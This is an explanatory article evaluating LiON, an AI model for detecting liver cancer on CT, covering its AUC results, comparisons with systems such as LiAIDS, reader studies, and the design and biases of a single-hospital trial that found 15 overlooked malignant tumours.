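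Experts face the same overlap. In *Training on contrast-enhanced ultrasound LI-RADS classification for resident radiologists*, expert radiologists rated liver lesions on ultrasound using a standard scale from 1 (definitely benign) to 5 (definitely hepatocellular carcinoma). They put 27 of 29 regenerative and dysplastic nodules in the two uncertain categories, 3 and 4, along with 16 hepatocellular carcinomas. The blood-flow patterns they judged are much the same as those CT shows.

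Another reason is that an AUC depends on which patients without cancer are in the sample. In a general sample, many of them have a clean liver or a simple cyst, so they are easy to rank below a patient with cancer. Many patients with cirrhosis have nodules, which are harder to tell from cancer, so the same model gets a lower AUC.

LiON's AUC of 0.924 in patients with cirrhosis is still well above that of some earlier software. *Artificial intelligence techniques in liver cancer*, a 2024 review, describes a CT model for telling hepatocellular carcinoma from other lesions in cirrhotic livers. Its AUC was 0.81 on the training data and 0.66 on outside data. That model's task was harder, though, because every patient had a suspicious lesion to classify. Most hepatocellular carcinomas arise in cirrhotic livers, so LiON's lowest reported AUC applies to the patients most likely to develop one.

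### From an AUC to a number of alarms

An AUC summarises every possible threshold, but a hospital has to pick one. The abstract gives neither LiON's threshold nor its sensitivity and specificity in the retrospective tests, and many combinations are compatible with the same AUC. A textbook simplification gives some idea of the range. If the scores of patients with and without cancer follow two bell curves of equal width, then

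$$\text{sensitivity} = \Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{specificity})\big)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same function in reverse. For 9,000 patients without cancer, this gives:

| Specificity | False alarms | Sensitivity at AUC 0.975 | Sensitivity at AUC 0.924 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 93% | 77% |
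| 95% | 450 | 87% | 65% |
| 99% | 90 | 67% | 38% |

LiON's real scores may look nothing like bell curves, so these figures are not estimates of its performance. But they show that a model with an AUC of 0.975 might miss 7% of cancers or a third of them, depending on how many false alarms the hospital accepts. The seemingly small drop from 0.975 to 0.924 could more than triple the number of missed cancers at the same false-alarm rate.

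The best comparison for real figures of this kind is an earlier Chinese system, the Liver Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis System (LiAIDS). LiON's team listed the LiAIDS paper as background in its trial registration, according to the copy on the trial-listing site Syfrah (2025). Ying, Liu and colleagues built and tested LiAIDS with data from 12,610 patients at 18 hospitals (*A multicenter clinical AI system study for detection and diagnosis*, 2024). The software finds lesions, discards any that lie outside the liver, and sorts the rest into seven types, three of them malignant. It uses three CT phases plus the patient's age, sex and medical history.

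The team tested it on held-out patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, on patients from three other hospitals, and on a prospective group (patients enrolled as they arrived) at Sir Run Run Shaw Hospital, which had also supplied training data. These results are for telling malignant lesions from benign ones:

| Test group | Malignant share of lesions | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
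|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 40% | 0.980 | 92.2% | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| Zhangzhou | 18% | 0.989 | 90.6% | 96.2% | 90.2% |
| Quzhou | 11% | 0.977 | 93.2% | 91.9% | 76.1% |
| Ningbo | 34% | 0.981 | 95.9% | 88.4% | 86.8% |
| Prospective group | 24% | 0.971 | 91.2% | 89.3% | 74.9% |

All five AUCs are within 0.02 of one another, but about one in 13 malignant calls was wrong at the training hospitals, compared with about one in four at Quzhou and in the prospective group. Zhangzhou had the highest AUC but the lowest sensitivity.

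Ying and colleagues then tested LiAIDS as a way to sort patients by risk, using 13,192 consecutive patients at Sir Run Run Shaw Hospital from May to August 2022. It classed 76.46% as low risk, meaning no lesion or a clearly benign one, and the rest as high risk. Doctors reviewed all the cases afterwards. The negative predictive value was 99.0% and the positive predictive value was 28.67%.

The 99.0% negative predictive value means that about 100 of the roughly 10,090 people in the low-risk group had cancer. The high-risk group contained about 3,110 people, of whom roughly 890 had cancer, so LiAIDS put about one cancer patient in ten in the low-risk group. Cancer was uncommon enough in this sample that labeling everyone low-risk would have given a negative predictive value of more than 92%.

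The team proposed the sorting so that radiologists could skip three quarters of their cases, but a hundred cancers could then go unread in four months. If the software only checked the radiologists' work, doctors would still read every scan, and the main drawback would be roughly 2,200 false alarms, or about 18 a day. Many of these would need no review, because the radiologist would also have called the lesion suspicious.

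For rarer conditions, a high AUC can be an even poorer guide to a model's usefulness. *A Multi-Center Benchmark for Abdominal Disease Diagnosis and Report Generation* (2026) tested several general-purpose CT models at two centres. One of them, Pillar, had an AUC of 0.93 for the pancreas at the second centre but an F1 score of 0.11. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, so it is low if either is low. Pillar ranked these patients well, but at the threshold the researchers used, either most of its positive results were false or it missed most of the disease.

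### How the choice of scans can flatter a model

A retrospective test needs patients whose true diagnosis is certain, and these tend to be the easier cases. For LiAIDS, Ying and colleagues left out patients whose doctors had diagnosed cancer without a tissue sample. They also left out benign cases with neither a tissue sample nor agreement between two senior radiologists, anyone already treated for a liver lesion, and poor-quality scans. Each exclusion is sensible, but together they remove many of the patients a radiologist would most like help with, such as someone with treated bowel cancer and a new 8 mm spot that doctors are reluctant to biopsy.

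The abstract does not say how Zhang and colleagues confirmed the diagnoses in LiON's stored scans. If they relied on pathology, the scans may include few obvious cysts or spots too small to reach, because doctors rarely take tissue from either. The same concern applies to *A Cascaded Approach for ultraly High Performance Lesion Detection*, which reported a sensitivity of over 99% on a collection of lesions confirmed by pathology.

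Tumour size also affects how hard a test is. The metastases in LiAIDS's prospective group had an average volume of 14.4 cubic centimetres, equivalent to a ball 3 cm across. That is more than 25 times the volume of a 1 cm tumour like those LiON caught. A few very large tumours probably pull the average up, but a test with many large tumours still partly measures the ability to find obvious ones.

LiAIDS found 89% to 95% of lesions under 1 cm, depending on the test group. PLAN, the 2023 design by Yan and colleagues, found only about a quarter of lesions that size. However, the two teams counted detections differently, and LiAIDS's figure includes many cysts, which are much easier to see than faint metastases. All the lesions LiAIDS failed to find were benign, so any cancers it missed in these tests were lesions it had found but classified as benign.

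Perhaps the most surprising result in the LiAIDS paper is that a version given only age, sex and medical history, without scans, separated malignant from benign lesions at the training hospitals with an AUC of 0.927. The version with scans alone reached 0.956, and the full system 0.980. Much of a high AUC can therefore come from how the sample was put together. If most of the cancer patients are old and have had cancer before, while most of the others are young and healthy, a model can rank them well without being much use on the doubtful cases.

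Such shortcuts may not transfer to other hospitals. In classifying lesions into the seven types, the version without scans was right 65% of the time at the training hospitals but only 17% at Quzhou. The full system's accuracy barely changed, at 88% and 86%. LiON also uses clinical data, and the abstract does not report how much of its AUC depends on them.

Models generally do worse at hospitals that supplied no training data, where the scanners, the timing of the dye and the patients all differ. LiLNet, another Chinese system from 2024, shows a typical drop. Its developers used scans from 4,039 patients to build and test three networks: one to separate benign from malignant lesions, and two to identify the type of each. *Deep Learning to Enhance Diagnosis and Management of Intrahepatic Cholangiocarcinoma*, a 2025 review, gives AUCs of 0.95 to 0.97 on the original test set and 0.87 to 0.94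 on 1,151 patients from four other centres. Accuracy fell from at least 88.6% on the original set to as low as 74.4% at the other centres.

Slice thickness can also affect accuracy. LiAIDS named the right lesion type 89% of the time at the training hospitals on slices of 5 to 7 mm, but only 73% on thinner ones. Thinner slices show more detail, so the most likely explanation is that the model had learned mostly from thick ones.

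A better retrospective test of AI as a safety net would use scans on which radiologists are known to have missed something. Hall's *Study Looks at Capability of AI for Detecting Overlooked Liver Metastases* reports one such test, of software from IBM Watson Health and the imaging company Guerbet, on 135 patients with liver metastases. The software detected metastases in 53.7% of the cases where radiologists had overlooked them. That is far below the sensitivities above, as one would expect when the easy tumours have been excluded, but it is still a lot of tumours that would otherwise have gone unreported. Because everyone in the study had metastases, it can't show how often the software would flag people without cancer.

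LiON's developers accepted that tests on stored scans were not enough, and wrote in the trial registration that large prospective trials were needed to establish "real-world clinical effectiveness".

### Radiologists reading with the model's help

LiON's developers also had radiologists read scans with and without its help. The abstract does not mention this test, so the results come from press reports. 赵 reports that LiON identified malignant tumours more accurately than ordinary radiologists. With its help, doctors took 27% less time, their sensitivity to malignant tumours rose by 11.5%, and junior doctors reached the level of senior ones. Xinhua gives the same figures. Neither report includes the number of doctors or scans, the share of patients with cancer, or the change in specificity. The lack of specificity data is a serious omission because any radiologist can raise their sensitivity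 by calling more findings malignant.

It is also unclear whether 11.5% means percentage points or a relative gain. If the doctors found 70% of cancers on their own, a gain of 11.5 percentage points would take them to 81.5%, while a relative gain of 11.5% would take them to about 78%. Among 1,000 patients with cancer, the first would mean 115 more cancers found and the second about 80. The gap would be wider if the doctors started lower. If the figure does mean percentage points, the doctors can't have found more than 88.5% on their own, because sensitivity can't exceed 100%.

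Ying and colleagues published a similar test of LiAIDS in full. Six radiologists read scans of 557 patients from the prospective group, 99 of whom had malignant lesions. The juniors had 5 to 10 years of experience in abdominal imaging and the seniors 10 to 20. All of them knew the patients' medical histories. They read the scans both with and without LiAIDS, at least a month apart so that they would be less likely to remember the cases. These are their results for malignant lesions:

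| Reader | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with LiAIDS | Specificity alone | Specificity with LiAIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior 1 | 36.1% | 85.4% | 76.7% | 89.9% |
| Junior 2 | 45.2% | 73.4% | 85.7% | 93.3% |
| Junior 3 | 49.4% | 72.8% | 80.4% | 93.1% |
| Senior 1 | 66.3% | 77.1% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Senior 2 | 68.8% | 69.5% | 89.4% | 94.6% |
| Senior 3 | 72.9% | 75.0% | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| LiAIDS by itself | 90.0% | | 90.0% | |

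Average sensitivity rose from 56% to 76%, a gain of 19 percentage points, or 34% in relative terms. Nearly all of the gain came from the junior radiologists. With LiAIDS, they did about as well as the seniors using it and better than the seniors working alone. Specificity also rose for everyone, so the doctors were not just calling more lesions cancer.

Yet all six doctors found fewer cancers with LiAIDS than LiAIDS found by itself, so they must have rejected some of its correct warnings. They probably saw the lesions, since with its help they detected at least 95% of all lesions, benign and malignant. Their remaining errors were mostly in classification. Most of them also rejected some of its false alarms, which explains their higher specificity.

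The junior doctor who did worst alone came closest to LiAIDS's sensitivity when assisted by it. Ying and colleagues suggest that this doctor relied heavily on the software. That was the right choice on this test, but a doctor who mostly copies the software adds little protection against its errors.

Whether juniors can "reach senior level" also depends on how far behind they start. AuntMinnie's *Just how much reader variability is there in abdominal CT?* reports that in the Mayo Clinic reading experiment on liver metastases, specialists in abdominal imaging scored higher overall than trainees, but the differences in sensitivity were not statistically significant. A junior would need little help to close a gap that small.

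In the same experiment, radiologists who spent longer on a scan tended to find more metastases, which is some reason to be careful about the 27% saving in time. With AI help, readers might need less time because the software marks the suspicious spots. They might also hurry over the parts of the liver it left unmarked, and a test that reports only average sensitivity would not separate these effects.

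RADAR, DAMO's newest system, produced similar gains in its own reading test. The system, which DAMO and a hospital in Hangzhou published in *Science* on 18 September 2026, covers 146 findings in 18 parts of the abdomen. According to the abstract, it was trained on more than 400,000 contrast-enhanced CT examinations and doctors' reports on them, so nobody had to outline tumours by hand.

*首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》*, an article from the news site The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026), describes a test with 26 radiologists from 14 institutions and scans of 300 patients. RADAR performed better on average than 23 of the radiologists, and the three who beat it were all senior. With its help, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10% and their reading time fell by 30.7%. It is again unclear whether the 10% means percentage points.

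RADAR's AUC, averaged over all 146 findings, was 0.913 on nearly 40,000 routine examinations, and DAMO has since raised it to 0.95, according to 夏 (2026), in *AI医生的“全科时代”来了 达摩院通用医疗影像模型登上国际顶级学术期刊 一次CT可识别超过146种病症*. Because these are averages over many findings, they can't be compared with LiON's 0.975 for liver malignancy. Ling Zhang, who leads DAMO's work on cancer screening, told 夏 that general and single-disease models complement each other because general models offer breadth and single-disease models offer precision.

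How doctors and software divide the work can matter as much as the model. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction* (2025) used stored ultrasound images from 11,960 patients to compare four ways of combining the same AI with radiologists in liver cancer screening. In the best one, the AI assessed the images first, and radiologists then checked the cases it had classified as negative. Sensitivity was 95.6%, and the radiologists' workload fell by 54.5%.

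### Reading in a test and reading at work

Reading tests usually include a far higher share of cancer cases than a hospital's daily list. In the LiAIDS test, 18% of the patients had a malignant lesion. Among 13,192 consecutive patients at the same hospital, the share was about 7.5%, calculated from the published predictive values. If a model had 90% sensitivity and specificity, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct in the test, but only about two fifths would be correct among the consecutive patients. Doctors who find that most alarms are false may dismiss them more quickly, which would reduce the gain they showed in the test.

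Doctors also have less at stake in a test, where their mistakes don't harm patients. At work, mistaking a cyst for a metastasis can frighten the patient and lead to an MRI scan and a biopsy, and dismissing a metastasis as a cyst can mean the patient loses the chance of surgery. In a test, some doctors may call more lesions malignant than they would at work, and others may try less hard.

Knowing that researchers will score every answer could have the opposite effect and make radiologists more careful than they would be at the end of a long shift. They also know that the test is about the liver, whereas on an ordinary abdominal scan they have to check the kidneys, bowel and spine as well. It is hard to say which effect is largest. Together they probably distort the radiologists' absolute scores more than the difference between their scores with and without AI, because both sets of readings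 take place under the same conditions.

A model that outperforms an ordinary radiologist working alone also may not outperform a hospital's usual process, in which senior colleagues check reports. At the hospitals in the LiAIDS study, one radiologist wrote each report, a senior colleague confirmed it, and a departmental meeting settled any disagreement. Shengjing Hospital also has senior radiologists review first reports. In a separate comparison by Ying and colleagues, on 183 patients with confirmed diagnoses, radiologists told benign from malignant correctly 97.3% of the time and LiAIDS 96.2%. The six doctors in the reading test, working without AI, had managed between 73% and 91%. The patients were different, so working conditions may explain only part of the gap between the two groups of doctors.

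The reading test and the hospital trial also measured different uses of LiON. Doctors had the model's help while they read scans in the test, but in the trial they wrote their reports without seeing its results, and a senior radiologist then reviewed the cases where the report and the model disagreed. Used as it was in the trial, LiON can't make the first reading faster, and every disagreement adds work.

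## How the two-month hospital trial was run

The trial tested LiON as an extra reader in the radiology department at Shengjing Hospital while the radiologists worked as usual. It is registered as NCT07153783 on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public trial register, so others can compare the plan with the results.

The team submitted the entry on 26 August 2025, six days before the first patient joined on 1 September, according to Syfrah. Data collection for the main outcome ended on 29 October, and the study ended on 7 November. MediFind's *AI-human Collaborative Diagnosis of Liver Tumors Using CE-CT* shows an earlier version of the entry, in which the researchers planned to include 10,000 patients and finish on 20 October. They ended up with 10,333 patients, or about 175 a day up to 29 October.

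### Who took part

Adults were eligible if they'd had a contrast-enhanced abdominal CT scan that covered the liver, included the non-contrast, arterial and venous phases, and was complete enough for LiON to analyse. They did not need to have signs of liver disease. In the copy of the trial's entry on the listing site ClinicalTrials.Veeva, one field gives an age range of 18 to 75, but the eligibility criteria set no upper limit. The abstract does not give the patients' ages.

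The team excluded the following patients. The reasons in the second column are the likely ones, since the registration doesn't give any.

| Excluded | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Upper-abdominal surgery in the past 30 days | Fresh surgical changes can look like disease |
| Liver transplant, Whipple procedure (removal of the head of the pancreas) or other major surgery affecting the assessment of the liver | The anatomy is too unusual |
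| Liver injury in the past 30 days | Bruises and bleeding can resemble tumours |
| Poor images, for example because of metal implants or movement | Streaks and blurring can hide or imitate a tumour |
| Missing phases, or a scan that did not cover the liver | LiON lacks the data it needs |

Patients who had only had their gallbladder out, or a minor procedure on a single lesion, could still take part.

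These exclusions are fairly light. The FDA, the American medical-device regulator, warns that studies overstate a test's accuracy when they include only the very healthy and the very ill and leave out the harder cases in between. The LiON trial included nearly everyone who came for a suitable scan, which makes it much more realistic than most tests on stored scans. It did exclude some patients who might have benefited from a second reading, such as people who had had a Whipple procedure. These patients have often had pancreatic cancer, which tends to spread to the liver.

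The criteria also allowed patients already known to have liver cancer. Some of them probably had large tumours that anyone reading the scan would notice, and such cases raise a model's score without testing whether it can catch cancers that doctors miss.

The three-phase rule seems to be a later addition. MediFind's copy lists the trial as already recruiting but has only three entry criteria, none of which specifies the phases. The change probably made little difference, because the earlier version already required images suitable for the software.

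### From the scanner to the specialists' meeting

A patient who had bowel cancer two years ago might come in for a check-up scan. As with every patient at the hospital, a first-line radiologist reads the scan and writes an initial report, and a senior radiologist reviews it, both without seeing any results from LiON.

LiON meanwhile processes all of Monday's eligible scans, and its results are ready on Tuesday. If the results match the radiologists' report, nothing more happens. If LiON has marked a spot that the report doesn't mention, the case goes to another senior radiologist, who is assigned to review such disagreements in the trial. This radiologist can decide alone or pass a difficult case to a panel of designated senior radiologists or to the multidisciplinary team, the group of specialists who decide difficult cancer cases together. The team may recommend another type of scan, monitoring,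 surgery, or a change in drug treatment.

The fuller description on ClinicalTrials.Veeva calls LiON's analysis "real-time", which seems to conflict with results that arrive the next day. A day's delay should seldom matter for a tumour that has been growing for months. The delay also helps the research, because radiologists can't rely on AI results they haven't seen, so their reports show what the hospital would have told the patient without LiON.

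The registration doesn't define what counts as a disagreement between LiON and the radiologist. LiON produces a score, while a radiologist's report may describe a spot as "probably a cyst, follow-up suggested". Someone has to choose the score at which LiON raises an alarm and decide whether a hedged sentence agrees with it. The choice of score also affects the senior radiologist's workload. Among 10,000 patients, each extra percentage point of false alarms means as many as 100 more reviews.

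### Which radiologist missed the tumours

According to the registration, the senior radiologist compared LiON's findings with the "primary radiological report". That could mean either the first-line radiologist's initial report or the hospital's finished report after the routine senior review.

The press coverage leaves this unclear. Zhao (赵) and Caixin (财新网) both refer to the doctor's initial diagnosis (*chuzhen*, 初诊). They use the term, for instance, in the case of a former bladder-cancer patient in whose liver the doctor had noted only a calcification. Xinhua writes only that the tumours had "originally been missed".

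If LiON was checking finished reports, two radiologists, one of them senior, had already missed each tumour. If it was checking initial reports, the routine senior review might have caught some of the tumours anyway. For example, if that review normally finds half of what first-line radiologists miss, seven or eight of the 15 malignant tumours would have been missed without LiON.

Some evidence suggests that the reports were finished before LiON's results arrived. The results came the next day, when a senior radiologist had probably signed off many of the scans. Zhang and colleagues also describe "amended" reports, and 财新网 calls the changes formal, which makes more sense if the hospital had already issued the reports. But a busy department may take longer than a day to finish a report, and a first draft can be amended too. The same hospital's follow-up randomised trial should be clearer on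 this, since first-line radiologists must save an unaided assessment before they see the AI's results, according to Tundra Space's *Pragmatic RCT of AI-Assisted Reading for Malignant Hepatic Lesions on CE-CT*.

### What the main result measures

A trial's primary endpoint is the result that its researchers choose in advance as the test of success. Here it was LiON's AUC for distinguishing patients with a malignant tumour from those without one. The trial would succeed if the lower end of the AUC's 95% confidence interval was above 0.900. The AUC was 0.952, with an interval of 0.942 to 0.961, so the trial succeeded.

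The target was not especially high, given that LiON had already scored 0.975 on stored scans. At the trial's 0.952, LiON wrongly ranked about one in 21 random pairs of patients, one with cancer and one without, compared with one in 40 on the stored scans. Some decline is normal when a model moves from selected scans to daily work. Under the bell-curve simplification used earlier for the stored scans, an AUC of 0.952 would give a sensitivity of about 86% if 10% of patients without cancer set off a false alarm, and about 51% if only 1% did. The abstract does not give the trial's actual sensitivity or specificity.

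The AUC measures LiON by itself, but a safety net is useful only if it catches cancers that radiologists miss. Suppose radiologists find 90 of 100 cancers. Model A finds the same 90, so it adds nothing. Model B finds only 60, but they include 8 of the 10 that the radiologists missed. Model B is by far the better safety net, although its AUC would probably be lower.

The overlooked tumours also had very little influence on the AUC, because radiologists had reported most of the cancers in the trial. The abstract doesn't include the number of patients with cancer, but the width of the confidence interval gives a rough idea, because it depends mainly on that number when most patients are cancer-free. Two standard formulas, which assume different distributions of scores, give estimates of about 400 and about 950.

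Even at the lower figure, the 15 patients are less than 4% of those with cancer. If LiON had scored them no higher than people with healthy livers, its AUC would have been less than 0.02 lower. The trial would therefore still have met its endpoint if LiON had found none of the tumours that the radiologists overlooked.

Evidence of a benefit has to come from the four secondary outcomes Syfrah lists: further measures of diagnostic performance, performance in screening for lesions, disagreements in detection, and amended reports. The last two are directly relevant to a safety net, but the entry sets no target for them. The team also wrote about "ultimately improving patient outcomes" and testing how efficiently LiON fitted into the department's work, but none of the four outcomes measures survival, quality of life or staff time.

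### What a trial with one group can show

This was a single-arm trial, in which every patient got the same intervention and there was no comparison group. That is less of a weakness here than in a drug trial. A patient who recovers after taking a new drug might have recovered without it, and only a control group can show how often that happens. In the LiON trial, the radiologists' report already records what they found without the AI, so when LiON detects a tumour, checking the report makes it fairly clear whether they had included it.

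The trial shows how many tumours LiON helped to find early, but without a control group it can't show how much patients gained from the earlier diagnosis. If LiON hadn't flagged a tumour, the patient's surgeon might have noticed it while planning an operation, or another radiologist might have found it on a routine scan three months later. A control group would show how many tumours are found in these ways, and how much later.

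It is also hard to separate LiON's contribution from that of the extra senior radiologist, because every overlooked tumour was found after a specialist carefully re-read the scan. Having the same specialist re-read a random selection of scans would also have found some missed tumours. That would almost certainly have been less efficient, since LiON directs the specialist to a particular patient and spot, but the trial provides no figure for the difference.

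The trial was also open label, meaning that the source of each result was not hidden from staff. The first-line radiologists worked without LiON's findings, but they may have known that software would check their reports. That could have made some more careful and others less careful, because they expected mistakes to be caught. The radiologist who reviewed disagreements knew that LiON had marked something, which could make a doubtful spot look more convincing or, after many false alarms, less convincing.

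The team could have addressed several of these problems by mixing some scans on which LiON and the report agreed into the set the senior radiologist reviewed, without revealing which were which. The number of tumours found in those scans would have shown what an extra reading achieves without LiON's guidance.

All the patients came from one hospital, Shengjing, which helped develop LiON. It is unclear from the abstract whether Shengjing also supplied training scans. If it did, LiON would have been trained on scans made with the hospital's own scanners and dye timing. LiON's benefit as a safety net also depends on how often the local radiologists miss things, which varies with their workload, their experience and how thoroughly colleagues check their reports. A hospital with fewer misses would have less for LiON to find and might still get as many false alarms.

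### Tumours that both readers miss

In the trial, the senior radiologist reviewed a scan only if LiON's result differed from the report. If both missed a tumour, nobody checked the scan again, and the study would record the patient as healthy unless the cancer was found another way.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have liver cancer and doctors investigate every suspected cancer that either the radiologist or the model flags.

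| Who flagged the cancer | Patients | What the study records |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist and model | 380 | Cancer |
| Radiologist only | 40 | Cancer |
| Model only | 30 | Cancer |
| Neither | 50 | No cancer |

The study knows of only 450 cancers, so it divides by 450 when it should divide by 500:

| | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 420 of 500 (84%) | 420 of 450 (93%) |
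| Model | 410 of 500 (82%) | 410 of 450 (91%) |
| Both together | 450 of 500 (90%) | 450 of 450 (100%) |

The bottom row would be 100% no matter how poorly the two readers performed, because the study counts a cancer only if at least one of them flagged it.

Radiologists and software tend to miss the same tumours, because features such as small size and low contrast make a tumour hard for both to detect. If their misses were independent, both would miss only about 14 of the 500 cancers, since 16% of 18% is just under 3%. Some tumours are not visible on CT at all.

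Specificity hardly changes, because 50 hidden cancers make little difference among 9,500 people without cancer. The AUC can change quite a lot. It is an average, over all the patients with cancer, of the share of cancer-free patients whom each of them outranks. Suppose the reported 0.952 covers only nine tenths of the real cancers, and that the hidden tenth had scores no better than chance. The true AUC would then be

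$$0.9 \times 0.952 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.907$$

and the lower end of its confidence interval would probably fall below 0.900, so the trial would have missed its endpoint. There is no evidence that LiON and the radiologists jointly missed as many as a tenth of the cancers. The calculation only shows how much the result depends on a number that this workflow can't reveal.

Statisticians call the practice of checking only the disagreements "discrepant resolution", or discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts typically advise against it because its estimates are biased. The FDA's guidance gives an example with 220 people, of whom 51 have the condition. A new test finds 44 of them, a sensitivity of 86%. Researchers then compare it with an older, imperfect test and use a perfectly accurate third test to settle the nine disagreements.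 Six people with the condition whom both tests missed are still counted as healthy, and the corrected table suggests that the new test found 45 of 46 cases, or 98%. One of the 45 was healthy but had tested positive on both tests.

The FDA's statisticians know of no valid way to estimate sensitivity or specificity from the disagreements alone, even with a perfect third test. They point out that settling disagreements by tossing a coin would also make the two tests appear to agree better. The method can show which test was right more often when the two differed. In the FDA's example, the new test was right in eight cases out of nine.

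The bias can reverse a comparison. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (*Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy*, 2014) simulated trials in which 50,000 people had two screening tests, one with a true AUC of 0.78 and the other 0.74. Only people with a suspicious result or symptoms went on to a definitive test. They set the thresholds so that the better test flagged very few of the cancers and the worse test flagged nearly all of them. On average, the worse test then appeared more accurate. The settings were deliberately extreme, but the result is a reason for caution about any claim that LiON did better or worse than Shengjing's radiologists.

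The remedy is to check some of the patients on whom the radiologist and the model agreed. This takes a lot of work because missed cancers are rare. If both had cleared 9,000 patients in the invented example, a random sample of 900 would include only about five of the 50 missed cancers. Rereading the same CT scans might not find those five, so the sampled patients would need MRI or many months of follow-up.

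The overlooked tumours that LiON found are still real, but the bias affects the AUC and any sensitivity calculated from the trial, because both depend on knowing about all the cancers.

### How the researchers decided who had cancer

To calculate an AUC, the team had to classify every patient in the analysis as having cancer or not. The abstract does not specify the reference standard they used. The registration describes one only for disagreements between LiON and the report, where a senior radiologist or expert panel "provides the definitive diagnosis". It gives no procedure for patients whose LiON result matched the report, presumably the great majority.

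Pathology can't have been the standard for most patients, because doctors don't take tissue from thousands of livers that look healthy or contain only a cyst. The study most likely used pathology for patients who had surgery or a biopsy, later scans or medical records for some of the others, and the original CT reading for the rest. The more patients fell into that last group, the more the hidden cancers would have raised the AUC.

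Even for the disagreements, an expert's decision is weaker evidence than pathology. The expert knew what LiON had found, which may have influenced the decision the researchers then used to score LiON. The FDA advises against judging a test by a procedure that includes the test's own result, because this will probably favour the test.

The trial left little time for follow-up to reveal tumours that everyone had missed, which should eventually grow large enough to notice. Syfrah gives an outcome window of "up to 90 days", but the study closed 67 days after the first patient joined, and a patient scanned on 29 October would have had only nine days of follow-up. If patients joined at a steady rate, the average follow-up was between five and six weeks. Many 1 cm metastases cause no symptoms in that time, and most patients would not yet have had another scan. The team planned to keep tracking only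 the patients on whom LiON and the radiologists had disagreed.

Other studies have dealt with the problem differently. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* scored the software against the radiologists' reports. The researchers then used chest CT to check whether the software might have been right in 11 of the disagreements, without changing the scores. This avoids the bias of discrepant resolution, but it counts every fracture that the software finds and the radiologist misses as a false alarm.

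In the LungIMPACT trial of AI for chest X-rays, experts reviewed 26,505 scans with disagreements, 94% of the total. The trial's paper, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, also reports that some patients later diagnosed with cancer had had a positive AI finding that the person reading the X-ray dismissed. Later diagnoses are useful evidence because they don't depend on the software's or the first reader's assessment of the original image.

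The LiON team could still collect this evidence. According to Syfrah, they plan to share individual patients' CT scans and clinical outcomes. If the data include patients whom both LiON and the radiologists had cleared, other researchers could check how many turned out to have liver cancer within a year or two.

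## What the 15 missed tumours show

The trial matters to patients mainly because LiON found tumours that the radiologists had not reported. Zhang and colleagues give four counts for these cases, and Caixin (财新网) adds a fifth, the number of patients whose treatment changed immediately.

| Result | Count |
|---|---|
| Overlooked lesions | 51 |
| Malignant lesions among the 51 | 15 |
| Amended radiology reports | 37 |
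| Referrals to the multidisciplinary team | 22 |
| Patients whose treatment changed immediately | 4 |

The units differ from row to row. One patient can have several overlooked lesions, so the 51 lesions may belong to fewer than 51 people, and the 15 malignant ones to fewer than 15. That may be why there were fewer amended reports than lesions, or the radiologists may have thought some lesions too trivial to add.

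The other 36 lesions were not malignant. The abstract does not identify them, but most were probably cysts, haemangiomas or focal nodular hyperplasia, which the registration lists among the conditions under study.

Benign lesions also account for much of the follow-up work. At most 15 patients had an overlooked malignant tumour. If each patient had one amended report and at most one referral, at least 22 of the 37 amended reports and at least seven of the 22 referrals concerned people with no such tumour. Adding a harmless cyst to a report lets a radiologist who sees it a year later know that it isn't new, but that is a much smaller benefit than finding a cancer.

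### Four patients or fifteen

The press accounts disagree about how many patients had their treatment changed. According to the business outlet Yicai's *阿里巴巴达摩院推出肝癌AI模型 精准识别1厘米微小肿瘤* (2026), which carried the company's announcement, LiON found 15 malignant tumours that doctors had missed, most about 1 cm across, and helped the patients get timely surgery or drugs. 赵 wrote in China Science Daily that the discoveries had changed these patients' treatment plans. Xinhua repeated this and credited China Science Daily, so its story is not independent confirmation.

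Caixin reported on 28 August that four of the 15 patients had a change of treatment, whereas the three accounts above imply that all 15 did. The abstract gives no number, only "clinical management changes in a subset of patients".

The accounts may be describing different things. The multidisciplinary team could recommend more imaging or monitoring as well as treatment, according to the copy of the registration on the trial-listing site Biotech Hunter. An extra MRI scan would change a patient's plan without changing their treatment, so all 15 patients could have had a new plan while only four had a new treatment straight away. Others may have started treatment later. Four is the safer figure for the trial's immediate effect on treatment, although it comes from a single news report that gives no source for it.

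The number four would also make sense if many of the 15 tumours were in patients already known to have liver metastases. Finding a seventh metastasis in someone who is having chemotherapy for six usually changes little, whereas finding a first in someone whom doctors thought free of cancer can completely change their treatment. The abstract does not report how many of the 15 were the patient's only known liver tumour, which would be a better measure of the discoveries' value than the total.

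Some of the coverage calls these early cancers. Caixin's headline is about diagnosing early liver cancer, and Xinhua introduces the subject as "early-stage liver cancer". If the tumours were metastases, as both outlets report, "early" is misleading. A bowel cancer that has spread to the liver is at stage 4, the most advanced stage, even if the metastasis is tiny. LiON may still have found the spread early.

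### The patient with the calcification

Caixin and 赵 describe one of the patients, a 65-year-old with a history of bladder cancer who came in for a check-up. Tests of liver function and tumour markers (substances in the blood that some cancers release) were normal. The doctor's first reading noted only a calcification in the liver, a small calcium deposit that is often a harmless remnant of an old infection. LiON's result indicated a metastasis. The doctors amended the report and recommended chemotherapy.

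The normal blood tests offered little reassurance, because the liver has so much spare capacity that a small tumour rarely affects its function, and bladder cancer has no reliable blood marker. The scan was probably the only one of these tests that could have revealed the metastasis, and the radiologist had already read it. Without LiON, the next chance to find the tumour would probably have come at the next check-up or when symptoms appeared.

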